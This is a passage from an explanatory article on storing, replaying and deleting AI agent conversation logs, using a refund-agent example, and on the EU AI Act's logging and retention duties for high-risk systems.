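4. The software deletes the text after a fixed period, for example 45 days.

The shop has to decide which contexts to save. OpenTelemetry's conventions describe a hook, which is developer-written code that runs at each model call and can upload the content. The hook should run even for calls that the telemetry doesn't sample, so without a filter the store would end up with every conversation. The hook would also miss runs that a preflight check stopped before the model call, which is why the compiler saves the context in step 1.

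If the setting that controls content capture is missing, the software should record no content. Daly cites Warp, a command-line tool with AI features, whose servers treat telemetry as off when a request omits the setting. Warp also removes secrets such as passwords from all AI interactions.

An engineer can often replay a failure from its identifiers instead of relying on saved text. A test copy of the compiler loads the same versions of the policies, tools and compiler code, fetches the listed sources, and assembles the context again. For the 180-euro claim, the engineer would see fraud-review go missing again, or find that the policy store had been down for a minute. Daly considers this a basic requirement for commercial agents, and his sample event for a search contains just what a replay requires: the identifiers of the retrieved items, the number of candidates and the policy version.

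Replay has two limits. The order record may have changed since 14:05, so the shop needs earlier versions of the record. The language model may also write a different summary the second time, even from the same history, so the shop must save the original summary in the protected store, along with the model version and prompt that produced it.

Short retention is especially a problem for silent failures. If the software deletes the text after a week and the customer notices a wrong refund after three, the evidence is gone. The retention period should be longer than customers usually take to complain.

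Deletion also has to cover every copy. Daly's team deleted items from their main store and found that their search indexes still returned them. One solution is to encrypt each customer's texts with a separate key. Destroying that key makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including those in backups. It does not affect extracts that someone has pasted into a ticket.

### What the EU AI Act requires

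Some operators must keep logs by law. Under Article 12 of the EU AI Act, high-risk AI systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works. The duty starts on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems listed in Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, which are built into regulated products such as machinery. According to the National Law Review, the date for stand-alone systems was 2 August 2026 until an amendment took effect in July.

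A refund agent is probably not a high-risk system. The stand-alone group covers uses in areas such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, so an agent that screens job applicants is much more likely to be affected.

Article 12 sets a minimum list of log fields only for certain biometric systems, though BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a company's draft guide, presents the list as if it applied to all high-risk systems. The biometric systems must log when each use began and ended, the database they searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result, so a record without content would not be enough for them.

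Providers of high-risk systems, meaning the companies that develop them, must keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. Other laws, particularly those on data protection, can set a different period. If a provider writes whole prompts into these logs, the six-month minimum may apply to the prompts too. Storing the conversation text separately may let the provider delete it much sooner than the failure records.
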